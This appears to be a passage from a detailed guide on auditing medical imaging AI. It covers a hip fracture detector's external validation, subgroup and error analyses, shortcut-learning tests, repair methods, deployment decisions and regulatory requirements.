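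The external test used X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The researchers started with 46 fractures and 100 healthy hips chosen at random. After exclusions, mainly for metal implants, 40 fractures and 41 healthy hips remained. The researchers ran the detector on these X-rays without retraining it.

The AUC was 0.980 (0.931–1.000), not significantly different from the Adelaide result. But at the operating point of 0.62, the detector found only 30 of the 40 fractures. The researchers had to lower the operating point to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. The table converts the results to errors per 100 hips.

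| Films | Operating point | Missed per 100 fractures | False alarms per 100 healthy hips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adelaide reader study | 0.62 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Stanford | 0.62 | 25 | 0 |
| Stanford | 0.0001 | 2.5 | 12 |

(The published sensitivity in the last row is 97.4%, which isn't possible with 40 fractures. The table assumes 39 of 40, or 97.5%.)

One missed fracture in four would make the detector unusable at Stanford, as Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge. The exact 95% confidence interval for a sensitivity of 30 in 40 runs from 59% to 87%, so even the upper end is well below the 95.5% in Adelaide. They consider the confidence intervals for the external test reassuring, which may be true of the AUC but not of the sensitivity.

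The AUC stayed high because the missed fractures still ranked above most healthy hips. Nine of the ten had scores between 0.0001 and 0.62, while 36 of the 41 healthy hips scored below 0.0001. The detector could still separate the two groups, but not at the cutoff score chosen in Adelaide.

In the thesis version of the paper, the team writes that it has no reasonable explanation for the shift and that a model with a stable AUC should also have fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. That doesn't always hold, because the AUC wouldn't change if every score fell but their order stayed the same.

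It's still unclear why the scores were lower at Stanford. The location of the fractures probably doesn't explain it, since 45% of the Stanford fractures were in the neck of the thigh bone, almost the same share as in the Adelaide reader study (89 of 200). The Stanford fractures may have been harder to see, but no panel of doctors read those films for comparison. The equipment or image processing may have lowered all the scores. Or the detector may have partly relied on something that accompanied fractures in Adelaide and was missing at Stanford.

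An auditor could begin to separate the last two explanations by comparing healthy hips' scores at the two hospitals, using log-odds to make differences between scores near zero visible. If image processing lowered all the scores, healthy hips should also score lower at Stanford. If the detector lost a shortcut that had appeared mainly with fractures, scores should fall much more for fractures than for healthy hips.

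A hospital shouldn't simply adopt 0.0001 either. With 40 fractures, a sensitivity above 95% allows only one miss, so the operating point depends on the fracture with the second-lowest score. A different sample could have given a very different value. The researchers also chose 0.0001 after seeing the results and measured its performance on the same films, which tends to overstate performance. To estimate a sensitivity of 95% to within 3 percentage points, a hospital would need about 200 local fractures that weren't used to choose the operating point.

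### The subgroup results

The researchers used the reader study films to compare the detector with the five radiologists separately for each sex, age group and type of fracture. Displacement is how far the broken pieces have moved apart, and a comminuted fracture has several fragments. The first six rows cover all hips, and the rest cover only fractures.

| Group | Detector AUC | Radiologists' AUC | Number |
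|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.996 | 0.979 | 160 |
| Women | 0.994 | 0.967 | 240 |
| Under 40 | 0.993 | 0.970 | 53 |
| 40–60 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 63 |
| 61–80 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 59 |
| Over 80 | 0.988 | 0.967 | 225 |
| Subtle fracture | 0.964 | 0.982 | 9 |
| Mild displacement | 0.998 | 0.969 | 61 |
| Moderate displacement | 1.000 | 0.990 | 56 |
| Severe displacement | 1.000 | 0.946 | 74 |
| Comminuted | 1.000 | 0.971 | 75 |
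| Subcapital (just below the head of the bone) | 0.999 | 0.980 | 66 |
| Cervical (through the neck) | 0.984 | 0.982 | 23 |
| Pertrochanteric (below the neck) | 0.999 | 0.958 | 105 |
| Subtrochanteric (lower still) | 0.970 | 0.968 | 6 |

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found no obviously abnormal behaviour here, and the differences between men and women and between age groups were small. The detector did worse than the radiologists only on subtle fractures. But these are the fractures doctors are most likely to miss on the first X-ray, so the detector's expected benefit depends heavily on finding them.

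Nine subtle fractures are too few to show that the detector is worse than a radiologist at finding them. If just one ranked below about a third of the healthy hips, the AUC would be 0.964 even with the other eight ranked above every healthy hip. Fitting a curve through five points may also have distorted some of the radiologists' results, since their lowest AUC is for severely displaced fractures, which should be the easiest to see.

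### Reviewing the ten errors

The detector got ten of the 400 reader study films wrong (2.5%), missing nine fractures and raising one false alarm. Oakden-Rayner reviewed all ten and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bones or joints. The team then searched the whole set and found six such hips, with either a severely deformed thigh bone head or Paget's disease, which disrupts how bone renews itself and changes the bone's internal pattern on an X-ray.

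The detector was wrong on three of the six. The example images published by Liu and colleagues appear to show all six cases: two missed fractures, one false alarm and three correct answers. The only false alarm among the 200 hips without fractures was therefore in an abnormal hip.

An error rate of 50% from six hips is very imprecise. The lower end of the exact 95% interval is the error rate p at which three or more errors in six would happen only 2.5% of the time:

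Σ C(6, k) pᵏ(1 − p)⁶⁻ᵏ = 0.025, summed over k = 3 to 6

This gives p = 0.118. By symmetry, the upper end is 0.882, so the true error rate could be from about 12% to 88%. The other 394 hips are the right comparison, and the detector was wrong on seven of them (1.8%).

Even 12% is far above 1.8%, but Oakden-Rayner chose this group because it stood out among the errors, so the evidence is weaker than the interval suggests.

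The researchers anticipate this criticism and reply that the audit is meant to discover possible causes of poor performance, not to prove a statistically robust effect. This is a good defence of looking for patterns in ten errors. Abnormal bone is a plausible reason for a fracture detector to fail, and a hospital that waited for statistical proof might miss fractures in the meantime. But the defence doesn't make 50% a usable estimate of risk, and Liu and colleagues want such findings confirmed in a large enough sample.

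The team already had enough images for a larger check, because the reader study had used only 400 of the 4,577 validation images. If abnormal bones were as common in the rest, those images included about 60 more hips with abnormal bones, all with known diagnoses and none used in training. At the published sensitivity and specificity, the model would also have made about 60 more errors on those images, which the error review didn't cover. Labelling the abnormal hips would have taken a radiologist some time, but it would have produced a much better estimate.

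### The missed displaced fracture

One of the other missed fractures was badly displaced, and a person would have seen it easily. In the University of Adelaide's announcement, Oakden-Rayner says that only the audit detected this failure and the errors in abnormal bones. The subgroup table does not show the missed fracture, since the detector's AUC was 1.000 for both moderate and severe displacement.

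Both results are possible because the AUC measures ranking and the published figures are rounded. Suppose the missed fracture was one of the 74 with severe displacement, and the researchers compared each of these with all 200 healthy hips, making 14,800 pairs. The missed fracture scored below the 0.62 threshold and the one false alarm scored above it, so at least one pair was in the wrong order. With one wrong pair, the AUC is 0.99993, which rounds to 1.000. It would still round to 1.000 with seven wrong pairs.

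The exact comparison behind each AUC is uncertain. If every row had used the same 200 healthy hips, the size-weighted average AUC of the four displacement groups would equal the overall AUC of 0.994, but it is 0.998. This doesn't affect the explanation of the missed fracture, because any AUC can hide a case that ranks high but falls below the operating point. A subgroup table should therefore give the number of missed cases at the operating point as well as the AUC.

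### Whether the detector was right for the wrong reason

The researchers also made Grad-CAM maps, which are too coarse to identify exactly what a model used. The maps tended to highlight the inner cortex of the neck of the thigh bone, which is the bone's dense shell on the side nearer the middle of the body. This edge forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that continues along the pelvis. Doctors look for a break in the curve as a sign of fracture.

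The maps rarely highlighted the outer cortex, even when a fracture had clearly broken it and the detector was correct. In the missed displaced fracture, the outer cortex was plainly broken, but the fragments lined up in a way that could be mistaken for an intact Shenton's line. The researchers suggest that the detector may have classified the hip as healthy because of this curve, though they warn that one error is weak evidence.

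This isn't good evidence that the detector is right for the wrong reasons. A broken Shenton's line is a direct result of the fracture, with no human decision in between, so it's a sign of disease and not a shortcut. If the maps are right, the detector relied too heavily on one valid sign. That could still be dangerous, because the detector would miss fractures that leave the line looking intact.

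The maps also can't rule out a shortcut. If the inner cortex is bright, the detector could have used the curve, the texture of the bone beside it, or something else in the same region. The earlier test by Badgeley and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because the Adelaide model kept an AUC of 0.99 on films matched for patient and hospital variables, but the Adelaide records contained few such variables.

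Editing the films would give a clearer answer:

1. Choose correctly detected fractures that visibly break both the inner and the outer cortex. Mildly displaced ones are easier to repair convincingly.
2. Make four versions of each film. In the first, repair only the inner cortex, so that Shenton's line is smooth. In the second, repair only the outer cortex. In the third, repair the whole fracture. In the fourth, make an edit of the same size to intact bone.
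3. Mix the edited films with real ones and ask radiologists, who don't know which are which, whether each hip is broken and whether the image looks real. Discard any edit that fails.
4. Run the detector on every version and record the change in log-odds and whether the answer changes at the operating point.

The expected answers depend on what the detector uses.

| Version of the film | If it uses both edges | If it uses only Shenton's line | If it uses only a shortcut elsewhere |
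|---|---|---|---|
| Inner cortex repaired | Fracture | No fracture | Fracture |
| Outer cortex repaired | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture |
| Whole fracture repaired | No fracture | No fracture | Fracture |
| Intact bone edited | Fracture | Fracture | Fracture |

Repairing the whole fracture tests whether the detector was right for the wrong reason. If it still reports a fracture after the repair, its original answer didn't depend on the fracture. Repairing the inner cortex tests the researchers' theory about the missed case. If this changes none of 60 answers, the true rate of changed answers is probably below 5%. The results are more likely to be a mixture than to match any one column, since the detector may use different evidence on different films.

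An auditor should also look for real displaced fractures whose fragments form a smooth inner curve, and compare the detector's sensitivity on these with its sensitivity on other displaced fractures. Because these films are unedited, the detector can't be reacting to traces of editing. There may be few such cases, but the hospital's surgical records are a good place to start looking.

### What the audit lacked

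The published methods describe subgroup tests and an error review but no tests on edited images, which Liu and colleagues recommend in the framework the audit was meant to illustrate. This is the most important omission for anyone checking whether the detector relies on shortcuts. The researchers had the detector, so they had the access needed to run these tests.

They also had no information on the Adelaide patients' race or ethnicity, so they couldn't tell whether the detector worked equally well across those groups. The missing records of X-ray machines and settings are just as serious, because networks trained on the New York hip films could identify the scanner model almost perfectly. If the Adelaide emergency department used one machine for patients who couldn't stand, for example, the detector could have predicted fractures partly by recognizing that machine, and none of the subgroup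 tables would have revealed it.

Eighty-one films from one outside hospital were enough to reveal the shift in operating point but too few to explain it or correct it reliably. They were also too few to repeat the subgroup analysis, because at the reader study's rate of one hip in 67, the Stanford set would have contained about one hip with abnormal bone.

The researchers offered to share the detector and the doctors' anonymised answers on request, but not the X-rays. Another hospital could therefore run some of the missing tests on its own X-rays.

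### Later trials

In 2022, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues planned a randomised trial to test the detector in a clinical setting, where researchers could also see how doctors use its answers. In *Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool*, Bonde, Kjærgaard and colleagues addressed that question for a different product by studying how it affected the accuracy of eight junior doctors.

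A large trial of another product is also under way in England. Oxford University Hospitals' *UK's first randomised controlled trial of AI-assisted fracture detection in ED launched* (2025) announced a study of RBfracture, made by the Danish company Radiobotics, at four hospital trusts. According to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Medical utility of artificial intelligence for fracture detection in the emergency department*, hospital sites are randomised as groups and switch between periods with and without the software. Radiobotics is paying for the study, which was planned to end in December 2026. The results will apply to RBfracture as those hospitals use it, so they can't settle whether the Adelaide detector is safe.

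## Deciding on clinical use and recording the audit

The audit of the hip fracture detector left open whether to exclude patients with deformed thigh bones. Liu and colleagues report that the risk of false alarms in these patients needed further monitoring. If more cases confirmed a failure mode, a suitable response would be to change the intended use to exclude them. Every preclinical audit has to end in a decision of this kind, based on how serious the failures are and what the hospital can do about them. A detector that sometimes misses a fracture may be acceptable if a radiologist reads every film within the hour, but dangerous if nobody reads them until the next morning.

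### Four possible decisions

The hospital can use the model as planned, use it with limits, ask the developer to repair it, or reject it.

| Decision | Evidence that would justify it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use | The model meets limits set in advance, including in high-risk subgroups, and editing out the top-ranked shortcuts rarely changes its answers | The audit missed a shortcut, or the hospital later changes its equipment or routines |
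| Use with limits | The failures occur only in cases that staff can recognise beforehand, or a study with clinicians shows that they catch the errors | Excluded patients get worse care, or clinicians come to trust the output too much |
| Repair and retest | The auditor knows the cause, and the developer has the data to correct it | The repaired model relies on a different shortcut |
| Reject | The failures are severe, and neither limits nor repair would prevent them | Patients lose a benefit that the model could have provided |

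Before clinical use, a model should be at least as safe as current care, so the auditor needs to know how often doctors make the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues point out that hospitals rarely measure this for a particular task. The UK's national screening programmes for breast cancer and diabetic eye disease are exceptions. For most other tasks, the auditor would have to ask doctors to read the test films, as the hip researchers did.

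The hypothetical collapsed-lung detector missed half of the collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Excluding patients without drains would defeat the purpose of using it in an emergency department, so the options there are to repair the detector or reject it.

Excluding a subgroup works only if someone can recognise its members before the model analyses the image. Liu and colleagues suggest that the technician who takes the image could send such patients down another route. That is easy for a patient with a metal hip but harder for one with Paget's disease, which may not be in the notes and may first show on the X-ray.

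Liu and colleagues also warn that exclusions can legitimise a two-tier health system. Suppose a fracture detector moves flagged patients to the front of the queue. Excluded patients can never move up, so they may wait longer than before the hospital bought the software. The auditor should describe the care that excluded patients will get, and the hospital should measure their waiting times. If most of them belong to one ethnic group or are very old, the hospital needs a way to make up for the disadvantage, such as guaranteeing that their scans are read within a set time.

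Rejecting a model is easier before clinical use than afterwards, because once staff depend on it, withdrawing it suddenly can harm patients. Liu and colleagues advise weighing that harm against the harm of continuing to use the model. When a hospital accepts a model, it should also decide how staff would work without it.

### Relying on clinicians to catch errors

Human oversight is the most tempting limit because it requires no change to the model. Liu and colleagues consider it sufficient for errors that are very unlikely to cause harm or whose harm clinicians can easily prevent. A false alarm on a normal film may qualify, but a missed collapse probably doesn't.

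Suppose 100 patients have an untreated collapsed lung. A doctor working alone would miss 10 of them. The detector flags 50, and the doctor confirms all of these. If she reads the other 50 films as carefully as before and misses one in ten, she misses 5 patients in total, so the software has helped. If she trusts the software and misses three in ten of the films it cleared, she misses 15, which is worse than having no software. The software helps only if she misses fewer than two in ten of those films.

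The only way to know the doctor's miss rate on cleared films is to test it. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, describes reader studies that compare clinicians' performance with and without the device. These studies are typically the main evidence for imaging software that supports a clinician's decision. For an audit, the test films should include many cases the model gets wrong, since a study with few model errors can't show whether doctors catch them.

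People also make characteristic mistakes. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, such as an incomplete search of the image. A reader who has found one abnormality is less likely to find a second. A correct flag for one condition could likewise lead a doctor to overlook another, so the reader study should include films with two findings.

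### Stopping thresholds fixed in advance

An auditor who sees the results before choosing a pass mark will be tempted to choose one that the model passes. The FDA recommends that manufacturers specify their criteria for success and failure before the study and justify them clinically. A hospital can do the same, for example by requiring the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in untreated collapses to be above 80%. A margin of about 10 points requires 62 such cases, and the detector would have to find at least 56 of them. If it found 55, the lower end of the Wilson interval would be 78%, and the detector would fail.

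Liu and colleagues recommend a second kind of limit, the hard stop threshold, for models already in use. It is a minimum level of performance, and if the model falls below it, the hospital immediately stops using the model. Everyone responsible for the model can agree on the threshold beforehand, considering fairness as well as average accuracy, which makes it simpler to act if performance drops too low.

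Chance also affects whether a model crosses these thresholds. Suppose the audit found a sensitivity of 90%, and the hospital decides to stop using the model if it misses nine or more of the next 50 untreated collapses. If the true sensitivity is still 90%, the hospital has about a 6% chance of stopping unnecessarily. If sensitivity has fallen to 80%, the chance of stopping is 69%, and at 70% it is 98%. A lower threshold for misses would catch a decline more often but cause more false alarms.

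The rule is also slow, because at one untreated collapse a week, 50 cases take almost a year to collect. The plan should therefore include triggers that don't need a sample, such as any event on the must-never-happen list, a new X-ray machine, or a change in which patients go to which room. Someone also has to follow up the patients whom the model cleared, or the count will leave out the collapses it missed.

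### Rebalancing the data and removing the artefact

If the hospital asks for a repair, the simplest approach is to change the training data. Liu and colleagues suggest adding examples of the cases the model gets wrong. If no more are available, developers can give the existing ones more weight or simulate new ones.

Rebalancing is meant to break the link between shortcut and disease. In the invented hospital, only 20 of the diseased films lack the letter. The developers could keep 20 films from each of the four combinations of letter and diagnosis, so that the letter no longer predicts disease, but they would lose 920 of their 1,000 films. Or they could keep all the films and show the network the rare ones more often. To make the groups equal, each of the 20 diseased films without the letter would have to appear 38 times as often as each of the 760 healthy ones. This would also stop the letter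 from predicting disease, but the network could memorise those 20 films instead of learning what disease looks like without a letter.

Removing the artefact is an alternative when the shortcut is a separate object. For the left and right markers on chest films, Liu and colleagues propose standardising their position, removing them, or recording the side digitally. Cropping out the ink raised the melanoma network's specificity without retraining. But removing the letter wouldn't help a model that detects nothing else, so its developers would have to retrain it on films without letters. Removal is impossible when the shortcut is the patient's sex or a scanner signature spread across the image.

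### Feature disentanglement

For shortcuts like these, developers can change the way the network learns. In feature disentanglement, they divide the network's internal features into two sets, one for predicting the disease and one for predicting the shortcut. They then penalise any statistical dependence between the sets:

Total loss = average of the disease loss and the shortcut loss + λ × dependence

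The number λ sets how strongly training favours separation over accuracy. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared distance correlation, mutual information and maximum mean discrepancy as measures of dependence. They also tested rebalancing by repeating rare images, and adversarial training, which makes the features worse at predicting the shortcut.

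One of the three tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs on CheXpert chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut. Another was to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial image filter as the shortcut. The third used handwritten digits. In training, the shortcut matched the label in 95% of images. The researchers trained each model five times on different parts of the data, and tested it on images in which the shortcut was unrelated to the label and on images in which the link was reversed.

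The table gives average AUCs. The last column shows how often a simple classifier identified the patient's sex from the features meant for the disease, where 50% is chance.

| Training method | Chest, no link | Chest, link reversed | Retina, link reversed | Sex identified, chest films |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% |
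| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 82% |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% |

Müller and Berens conclude that combining rebalancing with disentanglement works better than rebalancing alone. The retinal scan results support this, although the shortcut was artificial and the results for rebalancing varied widely between runs. On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone recovered nearly all the lost performance. The best combination scored only 0.01 higher on the reversed test, well within the standard deviation of 0.04 to 0.05 between runs.

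The combination removed more information about sex from the disease features. Based on the results of Yang and colleagues, this could make the model fairer at other hospitals.

The training time for disentanglement depends on the method. On the chest films, rebalancing took two minutes, rebalancing combined with distance correlation took three, and mutual information took 52. The benefit depends on how strongly the shortcut is linked to the label. On the retinal scans, the methods helped little until the shortcut matched the label in about 90% of images, but on the chest films several already helped at 70% to 85%.

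The benchmark tests repair under favourable conditions, because the developers knew the shortcut and had a label for it on every image. Each test also involved only one shortcut. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a network prevented from using one shortcut may use another.

### Correcting a finished model with few examples

A hospital may have only a handful of images in which the shortcut and the disease disagree. Delzer and Bender tested repairs under these conditions. For most of their tests they used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only eight images from each rare group in training and two in validation. They started with models that had already learned the shortcut and applied five corrections:

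- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, on equal numbers of images from every group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight to groups on which the model has been doing badly. The loss is Σ w(g) × loss(g), and w(g) grows when the loss for group g is high. Training needs strong restraints, or the network will memorise the rare images.
- P-ClArC finds the direction v in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut, and gives every image the same typical value z along it: h′ = h − v(v·h) + v(v·z).
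- RR-ClArC leaves the features alone but retrains the model with a penalty for responding to changes along v.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates edited images that flip the model's answer. An expert checks whether the disease has really changed. If it hasn't, the image joins the training data with its original label.

Two of the datasets were medical. One contained microscope images of tissue with and without breast cancer metastases, and the shortcut was the colour cast of slides from two hospitals. In the "two-sided" version, the colour matched the diagnosis in 98% of images. In the "one-sided" version, the colour was skewed in only one of the two classes. The other dataset contained 1,507 images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth, with follicle size as the shortcut.

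The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut. Most of the methods require labels showing which images contain the shortcut. In the last column, these labels had to come from SpRAy, the technique that clusters saliency maps.

| Correction | Tissue, two-sided | Tissue, one-sided | Follicles | Follicles, SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 75.4 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
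| DFR | 63.2 | 81.8 | 82.7 | 76.1 |
| Group DRO | 72.6 | 81.0 | 79.2 | 73.5 |
| P-ClArC | 72.1 | 81.5 | 76.6 | 78.3 |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3 | 75.1 | 79.8 | 68.8 |
| CFKD (needs no shortcut labels) | 78.7 | 75.4 | 83.9 | 83.9 |

No method was best everywhere. RR-ClArC added 26 points in the first column and nothing in the second. With SpRAy's labels, it made the follicle model worse than before the repair. CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets, including the non-medical ones, and Delzer and Bender consider it the most consistent. On the one-sided tissue images, however, it left the average unchanged and lowered accuracy in the worst group from 42.1% to 36.2%.

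The comparison also favours CFKD in some ways. Sidney Bender helped develop the method, and the "expert" was a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods didn't have. DFR's developers recommend using fresh images, but here it had to reuse images the model had already learned. Group DRO normally trains a model from the beginning, but here it had to correct one that was already trained.

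Choosing the best version of a repaired model was also difficult. With two validation images in a rare group, accuracy in that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one image shifts the average over the four groups by 12.5 points. Ordinary validation accuracy didn't help either. Before any repair, the two-sided tissue model scored 99.0% on its validation images but 55.3% on the balanced test.

SpRAy is an unreliable substitute for labelling by hand. Delzer and Bender couldn't get usable labels from it for four of the nine datasets. In the worst set of labels they did use, only 20% of the images SpRAy placed in a rare group belonged there.

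DFR came second on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight, and Delzer and Bender think the larger number probably explains the result. Before paying for a more elaborate method, a hospital should therefore ask whether the developer can collect more of the rare cases, such as X-rays taken before doctors inserted the drain.

### Why a repaired model needs a fresh audit

Repairing one fault in a model can make it worse in other ways. The model retrained on RoentMod's films began to underestimate second findings, and the pneumonia model that Haupt and colleagues retrained had a wider gap between the sexes in detected cases. The auditor therefore has to repeat the subgroup tests and the error review, as well as the test that the model failed.

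The repair data can also introduce new shortcuts. In one version of the tissue dataset, a black bar covered part of a few images from one hospital, all of which happened to show healthy tissue. SpRAy grouped images by the bar instead of the colour cast. A developer who trusted those groups might have corrected the wrong feature and left the model relying on colour.

The second audit also needs new images. Suppose a developer makes ten repaired versions of the collapsed-lung detector, all with the same true sensitivity as the original, 50%, and tests each one on the same 40 untreated collapses. If their errors are independent, the best of the ten will detect about 25 of the 40 on average, an apparent sensitivity of 62%. A developer who chose that version and reported this result would be reporting an improvement that was due to chance.

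The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the development team and asks manufacturers to identify which version of the model they tested. It wants to be sure that nobody adjusted the model to suit the test data.

A hospital can prepare for this by dividing its difficult cases into two sets before the first audit. If the model fails, the hospital can share the first set with the developer and keep the second sealed until the repaired version is final. With only 40 untreated collapses, neither set would be large enough, so the hospital would have to collect more. Some of the new cases should come from a place where the shortcut and the disease are linked differently.

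Changing only the operating point doesn't require retraining, but it does require measuring sensitivity and specificity on new cases, as the hip detector's results at Stanford showed. Liu and colleagues note that substantial changes to the model or its intended use can also lead to another regulatory review.

### What the audit report should contain

Liu and colleagues want the final report to include the documents collected, the ranked risks, the datasets, the test results, the plans for reducing risk and the decisions. The checklist below adds the tests for shortcuts and gives a suggested minimum for each item. "Without model access" means that the auditor cannot submit images or examine the weights, but may still have the developer's documents, the hospital's own images and a file of stored outputs.

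| Item | Minimum evidence | Possible without model access? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, intended impact, the hospital's actual plan and the list of events that must never happen | Yes |
| Model identity | Version tested, operating point and how the developer chose it | Yes, from documents |
| Ranked risks | Map of the clinical pathway, scoring scales and the candidate shortcuts in order | Yes |
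| Data | Source, dates, equipment and exclusions; a count of each candidate shortcut by diagnosis | Yes for the hospital's images; the developer must supply the training counts |
| Ground truth | How each diagnosis was established, who labelled the images and how often they disagreed | Yes |
| Data screening | Utility and detectability of each recorded attribute | Yes, if the auditor has the images |
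| Overall performance | Sensitivity, specificity and AUC with confidence intervals, separately for each hospital | With stored outputs |
| Error review | Every false positive and false negative, compared with correct cases | With stored outputs |
| Subgroups | Errors at the operating point for each combination of disease and shortcut; the number of subgroups tested | With stored outputs |
| Edited images | Change in score and flip rate for the top-ranked shortcuts, with control edits | No |
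| Saliency maps, if used | Method, randomisation check and comparison with an anatomical template | No, unless the developer supplies the maps and checks |
| Encoded attributes | A test of whether changing the encoding changes the errors | No, but the developer can run it |
| Clinicians and model together | A reader study that includes cases the model gets wrong | With stored outputs |
| Decision | The option chosen, its limits, the stopping thresholds and who is responsible for acting on them | Yes |
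| Gaps | Every known risk that nobody tested, and every document that the developer withheld | Yes |
| Next audit | A date, and the changes that would bring it forward | Yes |

An auditor without model access can complete most of the list but not the image edits, which give the most direct evidence of predictions made for the wrong reasons. The report should say that the edits were not done, and say so beside the decision, where a hospital manager will see it. If the subgroup results suggest a shortcut, the hospital could make the purchase conditional on the developer running the edits.

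The model's users need a shorter version that covers when the model fails and what to do about it. Liu and colleagues also want developers to tell users about every update, ideally with the reason. Hospitals should report errors to the regulator even when other safeguards prevented harm, because another hospital may not have those safeguards. Reporting also matters before clinical use, since a product that fails one hospital's audit may already be running at another.

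### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

The FDA issued its draft guidance on January 7, 2025. In July 2026, the FDA's website still marked it as a draft, not for implementation. The final version is on the B-list, the second of the FDA's two lists of planned guidance documents. Even a final version wouldn't bind manufacturers. In FDA guidance, "should" means the agency recommends something but doesn't require it, unless the text cites a law or regulation.

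The draft covers much of what an auditor would ask for. The FDA recommends test data from hospitals that didn't contribute to development, and suggests that three geographically diverse American sites may be appropriate. It asks for results broken down by characteristics such as age, sex, race, disease severity, equipment and site. It also asks manufacturers to assess, where the risk justifies it, how the model performs when the images change in foreseeable ways.

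The agency also warns about shortcut learning, without using the term. Its example is a model that uses demographic information because one group of patients was more often ill in the training data. The FDA presents subgroup analysis as a way to find situations where a device performs worse than it does overall. But an analysis by age, sex and site wouldn't reveal that a model relies on chest drains.

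The AI Act is binding law in the European Union. Müller and Berens include it among the frameworks that stress robustness, fairness and transparency. Its duties for high-risk systems aren't yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

Error analysis is a firmer requirement in the reporting guidelines for clinical trials. According to Liu and colleagues, it is a minimum requirement of both SPIRIT-AI, for trial protocols, and CONSORT-AI, for trial results. These guidelines apply to researchers who run and publish trials, so a hospital considering a product that has never been tested in a trial can't assume that anyone has reviewed its errors.

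The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists recommends auditing systems already in use, but the radiologist a department appoints could also audit a product before purchase.
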